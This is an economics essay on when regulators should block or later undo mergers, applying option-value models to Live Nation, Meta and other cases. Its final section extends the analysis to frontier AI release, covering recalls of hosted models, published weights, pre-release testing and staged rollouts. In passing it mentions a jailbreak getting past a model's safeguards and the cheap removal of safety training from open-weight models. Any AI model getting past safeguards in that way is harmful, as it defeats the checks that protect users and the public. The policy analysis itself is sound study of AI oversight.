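The department's March 2026 settlement again relies heavily on rules of conduct. As Houghton describes it, the settlement would extend the ban on retaliation by eight years, cap Ticketmaster's main service fees at Live Nation's own amphitheaters at 15%, let outside promoters sell up to half of their tickets through rival platforms, and limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years. The company would also have to sell 13 venues and set up a $280 million fund for the states' claims.

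Several intended beneficiaries of these terms oppose them. In September 2026 AEG, the ticket seller SeatGeek and an association of independent venues asked the judge to reject the settlement, according to Houghton (2026), in *NIVA, Rivals Slam Live Nation's DOJ Settlement*. They argued that it would increase Live Nation's control of live music. AEG's opposition matters because the department had counted on AEG in 2010 to become a strong competitor. But AEG also has an interest in tougher terms because it competes with Live Nation.

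The states that carried on without the department won on every main claim in April. The jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolized ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had illegally monopolized large amphitheaters and forced artists who wanted to play in them to use its promotion services. The law triples the $1.72 overcharge to $5.16 a ticket.

The ticketing verdict is strong evidence against the department's 2010 forecast that the conditions would produce enough competition. It is weaker evidence that the merger caused the problem, since Ticketmaster was already dominant. The other two findings concern concert promotion and amphitheaters, which were Live Nation businesses before the merger, so a different decision in 2010 would not necessarily have prevented those findings.

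The conditions also changed what the department could do later. By 2024 it was asking a court to separate businesses that had operated together for fourteen years. Approving a merger on conditions that fail can therefore be worse than refusing it, even if both options looked equally safe at the start. One case cannot show how often this happens, and some conditions work. But an agency that approves a merger on conditions should consider how hard the merger would be to undo if they fail.

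The remedy is still undecided. The states want Live Nation to spin off Ticketmaster or, failing that, to sell more venues and open its ticketing system to rivals. According to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*, the Justice Department argues that its settlement would help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win. The department may well be right about the speed, since appeals could last into 2028. Whether faster relief is better depends on whether the settlement's rules work better than the old ones.

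Politics has also complicated the case. The Justice Department sued under one administration and settled under another. In October, Live Nation disclosed previously unreported contacts with the White House before the settlement, including a call between President Trump and its chief executive, and state attorneys general have asked the judge to examine those talks. The longer it takes to undo an approval, the more likely that officials with different priorities will finish the process.

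### Whether agencies should challenge more cleared mergers

Patel nevertheless thinks the agencies should challenge cleared mergers more often. Some forecasts will be wrong, and if agencies almost never revisit the mergers they have cleared, those errors will keep harming customers.

He would allow such a challenge only if most of the agency's evidence points to substantial harm and the agency reasonably believes that some remedy would correct it. Requiring a workable remedy encourages early action, because a remedy becomes harder to find as the companies combine. It would also rule out challenges to some old mergers in the technology sector, however harmful those mergers were.

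Regulators who wait for evidence may still not get a clear answer. The GAO studied eight oil-industry mergers and found that six had raised wholesale prices. When FTC staff analyzed the same data with different statistical assumptions, the estimated effects varied widely. An agency that sues based on one such study could break up a company whose merger did no harm, at great expense.

More challenges would also affect companies that had done nothing wrong. Buyers would again face some of the uncertainty that the 1976 Act was meant to remove, and if they put off combining the businesses, customers would lose the savings from the merger. One study of American hospital mergers between 1986 and 1994 found that the merged hospitals' costs fell by 5% more than those of similar hospitals. A long investigation can also drive away staff, suppliers and lenders, even if the agency eventually drops the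 case.

Patel also worries that officials who know they can sue later will examine deals less thoroughly, or will let a doubtful merger proceed in order to collect better evidence against it. Late cases would also take staff and money from reviewing new mergers. Kwoka and Valletti also think early review is better, and conclude that agencies should err on the side of stopping mergers before they close.

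The Meta case has raised the complaint that undoing an approval is unfair to companies that relied on it. The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting Meta, attributes the suit to "regulator's remorse" in *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026). Facebook spent heavily on Instagram after the FTC closed its investigation, and a break-up would have taken away part of what it built. But the law has never promised that clearance is final, and a large company's lawyers know this.

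The risk of a later challenge would deter few useful mergers if it stayed small. Companies notified regulators of 2,111 mergers in the 2018 fiscal year alone, while Patel found four challenges to cleared mergers in nineteen years. Even with ten times as many challenges, the ordinary buyer would have little to fear. The risk would be greater for a dominant company buying a young rival, where the original forecast is least reliable and a mistaken approval may do the most harm.

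An agency can also reduce the cost to companies by reopening only the part of an approval that failed. In *Modifying Merger Consents*, Salop (2016) proposes that agencies review the conditions attached to a merger and change them if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Companies can already ask for relief when the market changes, and the proposal would give agencies the same right to seek changes. Under this system, the Justice Department could have planned from the start to check whether AEG had become a serious ticketing rival, and to require more if it had not.

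## Calculating whether to act before or after

Regulators have reason to decide early because late break-ups often fail, and reason to wait because early forecasts are often wrong. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models this trade-off mathematically. In the model, a regulator decides whether to allow an activity that may help or harm society. If the regulator allows it, its effect becomes clear after a while, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo it, at a cost. If the regulator blocks it, nobody learns what its effect would have been. Mergers are the main example, but the paper applies the same reasoning to oil drilling in the Arctic, genetically modified crops and mortgages that suit experienced borrowers but trap others.

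### The model

The model has two periods. The regulator first allows or blocks the activity. Blocking leaves everybody where they were, which counts as zero. If the regulator allows the activity and the firm goes ahead, society feels the effect for the first period and everyone learns how large it is. The regulator then either lets the activity continue through the second period or makes the firm undo it. Three quantities matter:

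- θ (theta) is the activity's effect on society in one period. It includes the firm's profit as well as everyone else's gains and losses, and is negative if the activity does harm.
- n is the weight of the second period relative to the first. If the first period is one year and the activity would then run for three more, n is about 3, or slightly less because distant effects count for less.
- k is the reversal cost.

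Once the effect is clear, letting the activity continue is worth nθ and undoing it costs k, so the regulator should undo it only if θ is below −k/n. With n at 3 and k at 30, the effect has to be worse than −10 per period. A merger with an effect of −6 would stay in place, although a regulator who had known the effect from the start would have blocked it. The FTC reasoned similarly when it left the Evanston hospitals together after finding their merger illegal.

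The expected value of approving the activity is

W = E[θ] + n × P(stands) × E[θ | stands] − k × P(undone)

An activity "stands" if θ is at least −k/n. The first term is the average effect in the first period, when the activity runs whether it is good or bad. The second term is the benefit in the later period, counting only the outcomes the regulator would let stand. The last term is the reversal cost multiplied by the chance of reversal. Since blocking is worth zero, the regulator should approve when W is positive.

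If the expected effect is positive, the regulator should always approve, because it will do at least as well as if it never intervened. If the expected effect is negative, approving can still be better than blocking, because the regulator can keep the good outcomes and reverse the bad ones. The value of approving falls as the reversal cost, k, rises. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's main result is that the regulator should block in advance only if the expected effect is negative and the reversal cost exceeds a critical level. For some activities that level is zero, and the regulator should block them however low the reversal cost.

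### A worked example

Suppose an activity would help society by 10 a year with probability 0.6 and harm it by 20 a year with probability 0.4. It would run for one year before the review and three years afterwards, so n is 3. Its average effect per year is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so a regulator who could decide only once would block it.

A regulator who can review the activity would keep the good outcome for three more years and undo the bad one:

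W = −2 + 3 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4k = 16 − 0.4k

This is positive while k is below 40.

| Reversal cost (k) | If the activity proves harmful, the regulator | Value of approving | Best decision at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undoes it | 16 | Approve |
| 20 | Undoes it | 8 | Approve |
| 40 | Undoes it | 0 | Either |
| 50 | Undoes it | −4 | Block |
| Above 60 | Leaves it in place | −8 | Block |

At a reversal cost of 50, the regulator should not approve the activity, even though it would undo the activity if it proved harmful. Being willing to break up a merger later is therefore not enough to justify approving it. At a reversal cost above 60, undoing a harmful activity would cost more than the three remaining years of harm, so the regulator would leave the activity in place.

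Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2011) use an earlier version of the model, with only two possible outcomes, in *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?* They split the value of approving into two parts. The first is the value of the activity if it ran for all four years whatever happened, which here is 4 × −2, or −8. The second is the option value of being able to stop a bad outcome, which here is 0.4 × (60 − k), because stopping it saves 60 in future harm and costs k. The option value is the only reason to approve an activity that does harm on average.

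Now suppose that the bad outcome is −60 a year instead of −20. The average effect in the first year falls to −18, and

W = −18 + 18 − 0.4k = −0.4k

Finding out the effect now has an expected cost of 18, which equals the expected later gain from the good outcome. Blocking is therefore better at any positive reversal cost. If the bad outcome were −70, blocking would be better even if reversal were free.

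### What duration and uncertainty do to the answer

A longer second period raises the critical reversal cost. The regulator will stop a harmful activity after the first year, so extra years only add to the benefits of a good one. In the first example the critical level is 15n − 5, which is 10 if one year remains after the review, 40 if three remain and 85 if six remain. The result assumes that k stays the same. If firms become harder to separate the longer a merger is expected to last, a longer life may not favor approval.

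The speed of learning matters in a similar way. If the activity would last four years, a regulator who sees its effect sooner allows less harm while learning and has more time left to use the knowledge.

| Time until the effect is clear | Bad outcome of −20 a year: approve if k is below | Bad outcome of −60 a year: approve if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 | 30 |
| 1 year | 40 | Block at any positive k |
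| 2 years | 20 | Block at any positive k |
| 3 years | Block at any positive k | Block at any positive k |

Halving the time it takes to learn the activity's effects makes the dangerous version worth approving, provided it is easy enough to undo. In the packaged-goods mergers with the largest price increases, most of the first year's rise appeared within five months. Facebook's purchase of Instagram is much less suited to approving first and reviewing later, because its effects took years to appear and reviewers still could not measure them.

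Greater uncertainty also favors approval if the average effect stays the same. If the possible effects are +20 and −35 instead of +10 and −20, the average is still −2, but the critical reversal cost rises from 40 to 85. If they are +5 and −12.5, the critical cost falls to 17.5. The regulator keeps the whole of a larger benefit but suffers a larger harm for only one year. Changing the bad outcome from −20 to −60 also made the effect more uncertain, but it had the opposite result because it lowered the average. So a regulator told that an activity's effects are "highly uncertain" needs to ask whether they could include large benefits as well as large harms.

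### Reviews that deter good projects

The analysis so far has assumed that the firm goes ahead whenever the regulator allows it, but a firm that expects a review may decide not to. In the example from the 2011 paper, two firms could improve their product by merging, but they don't know whether rivals will be able to match it. If rivals can, customers gain and the merged firm may make less money than before. If they can't, the merged firm gains market power and society may lose.

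Suppose the merger would help society by 10 a year with probability 0.6 and harm it by 5 a year with probability 0.4. The firms would lose 1 a year in the first case and gain 5 a year in the second. There are again three years after the review, and separating the firms would cost them 9. Without a review, the firms expect a profit of 1.4 a year, so they merge, and society gains 16 on average over the four years. With a review, the regulator would let the merger stand only in the case where the firms lose money, and they would lose 4 over the four years. If the merger proved harmful, they would earn 5 in the first year and then pay 9 to separate, also losing 4. The firms therefore don't merge, and society gains nothing.

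The regulator could fix this by promising not to review the merger. Better still, it could keep the review and compensate the firms if it orders them to separate. In the example, a payment of just over 10 would persuade the firms to merge, and society would gain 18.4 on average. The payment doesn't reduce this gain because it only moves money from taxpayers to the firms. If the regulator cannot pay, it could promise to undo only the worst outcomes. Ottaviani and Wickelgren doubt that many regulators could make this promise believable. Outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reversed an approval, but not what standard it applied.

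Lawyers have long complained of this effect. *Merger selection, evidence provision and the timing of merger control* (Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano, 2019) quotes a commentary on the Chicago Bridge case claiming that late challenges "paralyze markets". The paper's model supports the complaint only if the firms gain little, or lose, in the cases where society gains most. If the uncertainty is about how much a merger will cut costs, the firms and society usually gain together, and the firms have less reason to fear a review. The threat of a late challenge also has to be real, and American agencies have rarely challenged mergers they had cleared.

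### Reviews that discipline firms

A firm that expects a review also has a reason to behave better. Facebook limited how often people could forward messages on WhatsApp to reduce misinformation. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that the company may have been trying to win goodwill from policymakers who could act against it. It may also have been responding to bad publicity, so this example doesn't prove that the prospect of a review changed its behavior.

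A merged firm can use its prices to influence the regulator. Suppose the firm knows how much the merger cut its costs and the regulator sees only its prices. A firm with small savings earns 2 a year, and a break-up would cost it 9 plus three years of profit, or 15 in all, so it would sacrifice at most 15 in the first year to avoid one. A firm with large savings earns 6 a year and would sacrifice up to 27. If the firm makes a price cut that would cost either type between 15 and 27, the regulator can conclude that the savings are large, and customers get a year of low prices.

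This is demanding, because with these numbers even the efficient firm would make a heavy loss in the first year. In many cases the inefficient firm could afford to copy a smaller price cut, and both types would charge the same price. Customers would still benefit for a while, but the regulator would learn nothing. When there are many possible levels of savings, firms with the worst mergers don't cut their prices to pass the review. Those in the middle cut them just enough to pass, and the best set the prices they would have set anyway.

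The discipline effect can therefore interfere with the learning that justified the review. A merger retrospective that measures prices before a review may find good behavior that ends when the review does. Good behavior is also an unreliable signal when the uncertainty is about market power, because the firm with the most power over its customers gains the most from staying merged and so would give up the most profit to look harmless.

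### Firms that make themselves harder to undo

A firm can also protect itself by raising the reversal cost. According to Ottaviani and Wickelgren, Facebook had begun to integrate its platform with WhatsApp's, which would make a break-up costlier. They take the simultaneous failure of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in October 2021 as a sign of this integration. Integration can also save money and improve a service, so it doesn't show what the company intended.

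In the worked example, the regulator would approve an activity with a reversal cost of 30, since approving is worth 4. Suppose the firm then combines its systems so thoroughly that the reversal cost rises above 60. The regulator would no longer undo a bad outcome, and the approval would be worth −8. A regulator who expects this should block the activity at the start, even though the reversal cost is only 30 on the day of approval.

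Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a firm will choose a higher reversal cost than is best for society. It doesn't always want the highest possible cost, because it has to pay that cost if the regulator undoes the merger anyway. The regulator could threaten to undo any merger in which the firm had raised the cost unnecessarily, but it would have to say in advance how much integration was necessary. It could instead require the firms to keep their systems separate as a condition of approval. That would keep the reversal cost down, but the regulator would learn little about the effects of full integration. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that conditions that prevent learning make approval much like blocking.

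Deterrence, discipline and manipulation all reduce the number of reversals, because firms abandon some projects, behave better in others and make the rest too expensive to undo. So the rarity of challenges to cleared mergers is not good evidence that agencies made few mistakes.

### How timing changes the evidence

In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the firm knows no more than the regulator when it decides to merge. Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano instead assume that the firms know whether their merger is good or bad, and that both the firms and the authority have to spend money to prove anything.

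The authority pays to collect evidence of harm, and the firms then decide whether to pay for a defense. Suppose that a merger is worth 10 to the firms, and that a defense costs 6 and would succeed half the time. If the authority reviews the merger before closing, a defense is worth 0.5 × 10, or 5, which is less than it costs, so the firms give up. If the authority reviews the merger after closing and a break-up would cost the firms another 9, a successful defense saves them 19. A defense is then worth 0.5 × 19, or 9.5, so the firms fight.

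Late review therefore produces more evidence from the firms. This makes the authority less likely to stop a good merger by mistake, but it also makes a harmful, profitable merger harder to stop. Late review also deters some firms from merging, because they risk paying for a break-up. In this model, the deterred mergers are always harmful, whereas in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's, review can deter good ones. The results differ because firms in this model know when their merger is harmful, while firms in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's don't and may abandon a useful one.

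Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano conclude that late review works better when many mergers are either very good or very bad, and early review works better when most have almost equal harms and benefits. Many of the packaged-goods mergers changed prices only modestly, which favors early review, though the model has no numerical cutoff to compare them with.

Timing also affects what evidence is available. Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano (2013), in *Ex post or ex ante?*, assume that firms can prove cost savings only after they have merged, and give two cases. In 2012 the European Commission blocked Deutsche Börse's merger with NYSE Euronext, which would have created a near monopoly in European financial derivatives. The companies claimed about €3 billion in savings, but the Commission could not verify most of the gains in advance. The FTC reviewed Genzyme's purchase of Novazyme only after the deal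 had closed. Although the merger had created a monopoly, the FTC dropped the case in 2004 because two years of evidence showed benefits and no harm to competition. An early review might well have blocked that merger based on market structure alone.

This favors late review, but the 2013 model also includes a problem with it. If evidence of savings is moderately expensive, firms with harmful mergers have more reason to pay for it than firms with good ones, which expect to pass without it. The authority may then know less after the merger than its extra year or two of data would suggest. Late review works best when both sides can produce evidence cheaply.

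### Liability or prior regulation

Long before these models, economists had compared safety rules with lawsuits as ways of preventing accidents. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, assumed that firms know how much harm they could do and the regulator doesn't. Liability makes use of that knowledge, because a firm that could do more harm expects to pay more and so takes more care. But some victims never sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source, and some firms could not pay for all the harm they cause, so firms take too little care. A safety rule doesn't depend on victims suing or firms being able to pay, but a regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them.

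Suppose an accident would cause $100,000 of harm at one plant and $400,000 at another. A plant that spends x thousand dollars on safety has a 1 in (1 + x) chance of an accident. Victims sue 64% of the time. The table compares each plant's safety spending, and the total includes the expected harm.

| Arrangement | Less dangerous plant spends | More dangerous plant spends | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
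| Ideal | $9,000 | $19,000 | $58,000 |
| Liability alone | $7,000 | $15,000 | $59,500 |
| One safety rule alone | $14,800 | $14,800 | $61,200 |
| Liability and a rule of $9,000 | $9,000 | $15,000 | $59,000 |

The best rule is much lower when it is combined with liability. A rule of $14,800 is a poor compromise between the two plants. With liability, the rule only has to correct the less dangerous plant, because the threat of a lawsuit already makes the more dangerous plant spend more. Shavell found that using both is usually best, unless liability is so weak that it makes no firm do more than the rule requires. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, he also considered administrative costs and suggested that they help explain why governments leave many ordinary accidents to the courts but regulate major health and environmental hazards directly.

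Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine regulation before harm with liability after it. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and the firm cannot be sure how much care the court will expect. The firm may escape liability, which gives it less reason to be careful, but every extra precaution lowers the chance that the court will blame it, so it may also be more careful than it needs to be. In their model, the firm takes too little care if the legal standard is very unclear, because a little more care then hardly changes its chances in court.

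Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of an unclear standard and car accidents as an example of a clear one. A minimum safety rule can correct the carelessness that may result from an unclear standard. Like Shavell, they concluded that this minimum should be lower than if the rule were used alone. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) called the result a conjecture and set out to complete the argument. *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) makes a similar case for harms such as death, for which money cannot fully compensate the victim.

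Ottaviani and Wickelgren reach a similar conclusion about approvals: a regulator who can act later should often be more lenient at the start. By the same reasoning, the regulator should be stricter at the start if later action is unlikely or ineffective, as the record of American break-ups suggests it is. The newer model's results depend on what the regulator might learn from watching an activity, which neither Shavell nor Kolstad and colleagues considered.

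### Option value when waiting also teaches

Option value entered environmental economics through a problem that resembles merger review but has the opposite answer. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop natural land when the development can't be reversed and the land's future value is uncertain. A planner who waits can still build later, after learning more about what the land is worth. Comparing only today's expected costs and benefits leaves out this advantage of waiting, so it makes development look better than it is. Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

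Option value is a reason to refuse in Arrow and Fisher's problem but a reason to approve in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's, because the two make different assumptions about how the decision-maker learns. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe Arrow and Fisher's case as "independent learning", meaning that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's regulator learns only by allowing the activity.

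In the worked example, suppose that the regulator would learn the effect after a year even if it blocked the activity. It could then wait, and approve the activity for the remaining three years if the effect was good. Waiting is worth 3 × 0.6 × 10, or 18. Approving immediately is worth 16 − 0.4k, so waiting is better at any reversal cost. If the bad outcome is −10 instead of −20, the activity helps society by 2 a year on average. Approving immediately is then worth 20 − 0.4k, which beats waiting only if k is below 5. Under Ottaviani and Wickelgren's assumption, the regulator should always approve an activity that is good on average, but it should often wait if it can learn the effect without approving the activity.

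Mergers are somewhere between these two cases. An authority can't find out how well two firms work together while they are apart. But once Facebook's purchase of Instagram was approved, no one could observe whether Instagram would have become a strong rival on its own. An authority that approves a merger sees how the market works with it but not how it would have worked without it, and an authority that blocks one sees the reverse. When the target is a young company with no comparable rivals, the authority may therefore learn much less from an approval than the model assumes.

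Clinical trials offer a third way to learn, because they take place before approval. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani 2019) models this kind of research. *Regulation with Experimentation*, a later paper by Henry and colleagues, adds a second stage in which the regulator keeps monitoring the product after approval and can withdraw it if the evidence is bad enough. In that model, information is imperfect at both stages.

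Even a fairly unreliable test can change the decision. Suppose that a quick, cheap test gives the right answer four times in five. An activity passes if it is good and the test is right (probability 0.48) or if it is bad and the test is wrong (0.08). If the regulator approves only activities that pass, and can still review them after a year, approval is worth

0.48 × 40 − 0.08 × (20 + k) = 17.6 − 0.08k

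Without the test, the regulator had to block whenever the reversal cost, k, was above 40. With it, the regulator should approve activities that pass, however high k is, because the policy is worth 12.8 even when k is too high for a reversal. In the dangerous version, where the bad outcome is −60, approving without a test was never worthwhile. With the test, the policy is worth 14.4 − 0.08k, which is positive until k reaches 180. The test is worth more than a lower reversal cost because it also prevents most of the first year's harm.

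A regulator can also learn from other approvals, provided someone studies the outcomes. After twenty similar mergers, it can better predict the effects of the twenty-first. Ottaviani and Wickelgren expect this to happen in digital markets and suggest that it may be sensible to shift toward earlier control as knowledge builds up. Their model therefore undervalues the first approvals of a new kind, because it counts what the regulator learns about one activity but not how that knowledge helps it judge the next.

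### Weak reviews, failed reversals and lasting harm

The model also assumes that the review always finds the truth. If the regulator in the first example notices only half of the bad outcomes, the value of approving falls from 16 − 0.4k to 4 − 0.2k, and the critical reversal cost falls from 40 to 20. These figures don't yet account for harmless activities that the regulator undoes by mistake.

Undoing an activity does not always end the harm either. If the regulator notices every bad outcome but only half of the reversals work, approving is worth 4 − 0.4k and the critical level falls to 10. This assumption is not especially pessimistic, because many of the assets that merged companies sold on the orders of American agencies later left the market. A court may also refuse to order the reversal, as in the Meta case.

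The calculation is the same if every reversal works but leaves half the harm behind. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes that pollution has filled with algae. After a town treats its sewage, the nutrients in the lake bottom can keep the algae growing for years. The trout may never return, because another fish has taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann use such cases to apply option value to harm from failing to act. A regulator who restricts pollution too early can relax the rule later, but one who acts after the trout have gone may be unable to bring them back.

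The choice also depends on whose costs count. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the firm's costs the same weight as everyone else's, whereas most competition authorities consider only customers. If the firm pays the whole reversal cost, such an authority can ignore k and undo any merger that harms customers. In the first example, approval would then be worth 16 however expensive the break-up was, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that blocking in advance would almost never be best. Authorities still rely mainly on early review, perhaps partly because customers often bear some of the cost, as the FTC feared in the Evanston case. If some of the cost falls on outsiders, the original results mostly hold, and a firm that wants to avoid a break-up has a reason to raise the cost to outsiders.

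Finally, the model assumes that the regulator wants only what is best for society. Bougette, Budzinski and Marty (2024) drop this assumption in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post in Competition Law Enforcement*. Officials may choose cases that improve their reputation, avoid ones they could lose in court, or make comfortable deals with the companies they oversee. Bougette and colleagues argue that early control works best when the effects of an activity are well understood and the authority works well. They prefer late control when the effects are hard to predict and the authority is prone to such problems, partly because customers and rivals can then bring their own lawsuits if officials do nothing.

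Their preference for late control under uncertainty matches Ottaviani and Wickelgren's only when reversal is easy. If an activity does harm on average and would be very hard to undo, private lawsuits would come after most of the damage, so an imperfect official who can block it may still be the better choice.

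## Where the merger comparison holds for frontier AI and where it fails

A regulator can evaluate the release of an AI model with the same calculation it uses for a merger. In the worked example, an activity would either help society by 10 a year (probability 0.6) or harm it by 20 a year (probability 0.4), with a review after the first of four years. Approving it was worth 16 − 0.4k, where k is the reversal cost. Some of these inputs are more favorable to the regulator for frontier AI than for mergers, and others are much worse.

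### Taking a model back

In June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to disable its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after launch, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic called the order disproportionate. By comparison, the Chicago Bridge merger took about seven years to break up. Customers reach a hosted model over the internet, so the developer can switch it off for everyone at once.

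A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can then run the model, and ordering the developer to withdraw it won't remove those copies. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites Meta's LLaMA model as an example of accidental release. It adds that people can strip the safety training from some models for as little as $200.

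Publishing weights therefore belongs in the last row of the earlier table, where reversal costs too much to attempt and approval is worth −8. Merging companies take months or years to become hard to separate, but a developer can make weights hard to recall in an afternoon. A regulator should decide on hosting and publishing separately. It can allow hosting and postpone publishing, and a year of hosted use will give some evidence of what would happen if the weights were public.

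Hosted models also become harder to withdraw as people build on them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of how businesses adopt AI, assumes that a firm cannot recover the cost of full deployment. The firm can pay that cost now, run a cheaper pilot first, or wait. Withdrawing a model does little damage while most customers are only piloting it, but could do a great deal once it runs hospitals' records or a government's benefits system. As with mergers, the k that matters is the cost of reversal at the time of the review rather than at launch, although customers can often reduce it by going back to an older model.

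### Testing before release

A developer can test a finished model before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas nobody can run a trial merger to see what happens to prices. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing showed that it fell short of the company's safety standards. Two days later, Google said it would for now give only a limited group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

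In the worked example, waiting a year to learn the effect was worth 18. If the regulator learns it from a test that costs c, waiting is worth 18 − c.

| Reversal cost (k) | Value of approving now | Testing first is better if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2 |
| 20 | 8 | 10 |
| 40 or more | 0 or less, so the regulator would otherwise block | 18 |

Testing is most valuable for models that would be hard to recall. If the developer could withdraw a hosted model without loss, a year's delay is barely worthwhile, and a quick test or a limited release would be better.

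Tests can also miss harms that appear in use. Suppose a model does serious harm once in ten million conversations. A test of 100,000 conversations would miss the problem about 99 times in 100, while 100 million conversations after release would produce about ten cases. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that laboratory tests can reveal a technology's direct effects but not how people will adapt to it. In schools, for example, AI might at first make assessment harder and discourage students, and later give them new ways to learn.

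A test before release also comes too late for some dangers. CFG notes that by the time tests find a model dangerous, it already exists inside the company, so somebody could steal or leak it. CFG wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to demand safety guarantees before development starts. Mergers have no close equivalent to this early risk, since two firms that have only agreed to merge can do little harm. The risk of theft or leaks is a good argument for security during development, but a regulator who acts that early has to rely on forecasts, as merger authorities do.

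### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether an economic model of AI regulation favors speed or delay depends largely on how society is assumed to learn about harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that it learns as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors have adopted the new technology.

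The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the chance that the technology is disastrous is 20%, and the average wait for the disaster is 20 years. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

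Faster progress delays adoption in sectors where the technology's damage would exceed its benefits, and speeds it up where the damage would be smaller. The delay occurs because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster progress also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

These timescales depend heavily on the assumption that disasters take 20 years on average to appear. Under that assumption, 20 years without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one only from 20% to about 8%. If disasters appeared after two years on average, the estimate would fall that far in two years. The calibration is therefore weak evidence about how many decades to wait, but the argument for starting slowly when adoption is hard to reverse doesn't depend on the calibration.

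Gans assumes that harm shows up only when people use the technology, and that wider use makes it more likely to show up. The table below uses his model and the numbers in the worked example to calculate the share of users who should get the AI model in the first period. There is one period before the review and one after it, and the second counts for 0.9 as much as the first. The last two columns replace learning by use with a laboratory test that catches four out of five harmful models.

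| Chance that the model is harmful | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Laboratory test, reversible | Laboratory test, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Everyone | 59% | Everyone | Nobody until the test is done |
| 35% | Everyone | 46% | Nobody until the test is done | Nobody until the test is done |
| 40% | Everyone | Nobody | Nobody until the test is done | Nobody until the test is done |

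If the regulator could not learn, it would release the model to everyone at 30% and to nobody at 35% or 40%. So if release is reversible and only use reveals harm, a pessimistic regulator should still release the model, as Ottaviani and Wickelgren also found. If release is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should hold back and a mildly pessimistic one should allow partial use. Once a decent test exists, there is little reason to release a model just to learn from it.

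Hosted models are closest to the reversible columns, and models with published weights are closest to the irreversible ones. Gans also finds that preparing for harm, for example by investing in cybersecurity, can reduce the need to learn by use, because it leaves less damage to avoid.

### Starting with a small release

AI also allows a step between approval and refusal, since a developer can release a model to a small share of its users, such as 2%. A merger can't be limited to a share of the companies' customers in this way.

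Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this kind of trial. The more people take part, the more likely the trial is to reveal the model's harms, but the more harm it does if the model is bad. Let N be the number of potential users, κ the number of participants who would reveal the harms for certain, and Λ the expected gain from the information divided by the expected net loss on each participant. In one version of the model, the best trial size is

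κ × (½ × Λ × N/κ)²

Suppose N is 100 million, κ is 10 million and society's Λ is 0.1. The trial should have 2.5 million participants, which gives an even chance of finding the harms. A developer that ignores most of the harm to outsiders and is optimistic about the rest has a higher Λ. If its Λ is 0.16, it would run a trial with 6.4 million participants. If it thinks the risk is small enough, it will skip the trial and release the model to everyone.

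Guerreiro and colleagues show that charging the developer for harm corrects its incentives only if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. An optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism, but the regulator would have to know what the developer really believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is. They propose that the regulator decide whether a trial is necessary and then use the results to decide whether the developer may release the model widely or must withdraw it. Merger control already works without knowing what the companies privately expect, and this result is a good reason for AI regulation to do the same.

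Guerreiro and colleagues mention Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real trial of this kind. A small release limits the harm only if the harm grows with the number of users, as it does in their model. Harm from fraud or bad advice probably does, but one participant who got help building a biological weapon might be enough to cause severe harm, so a regulator would also have to control who takes part.

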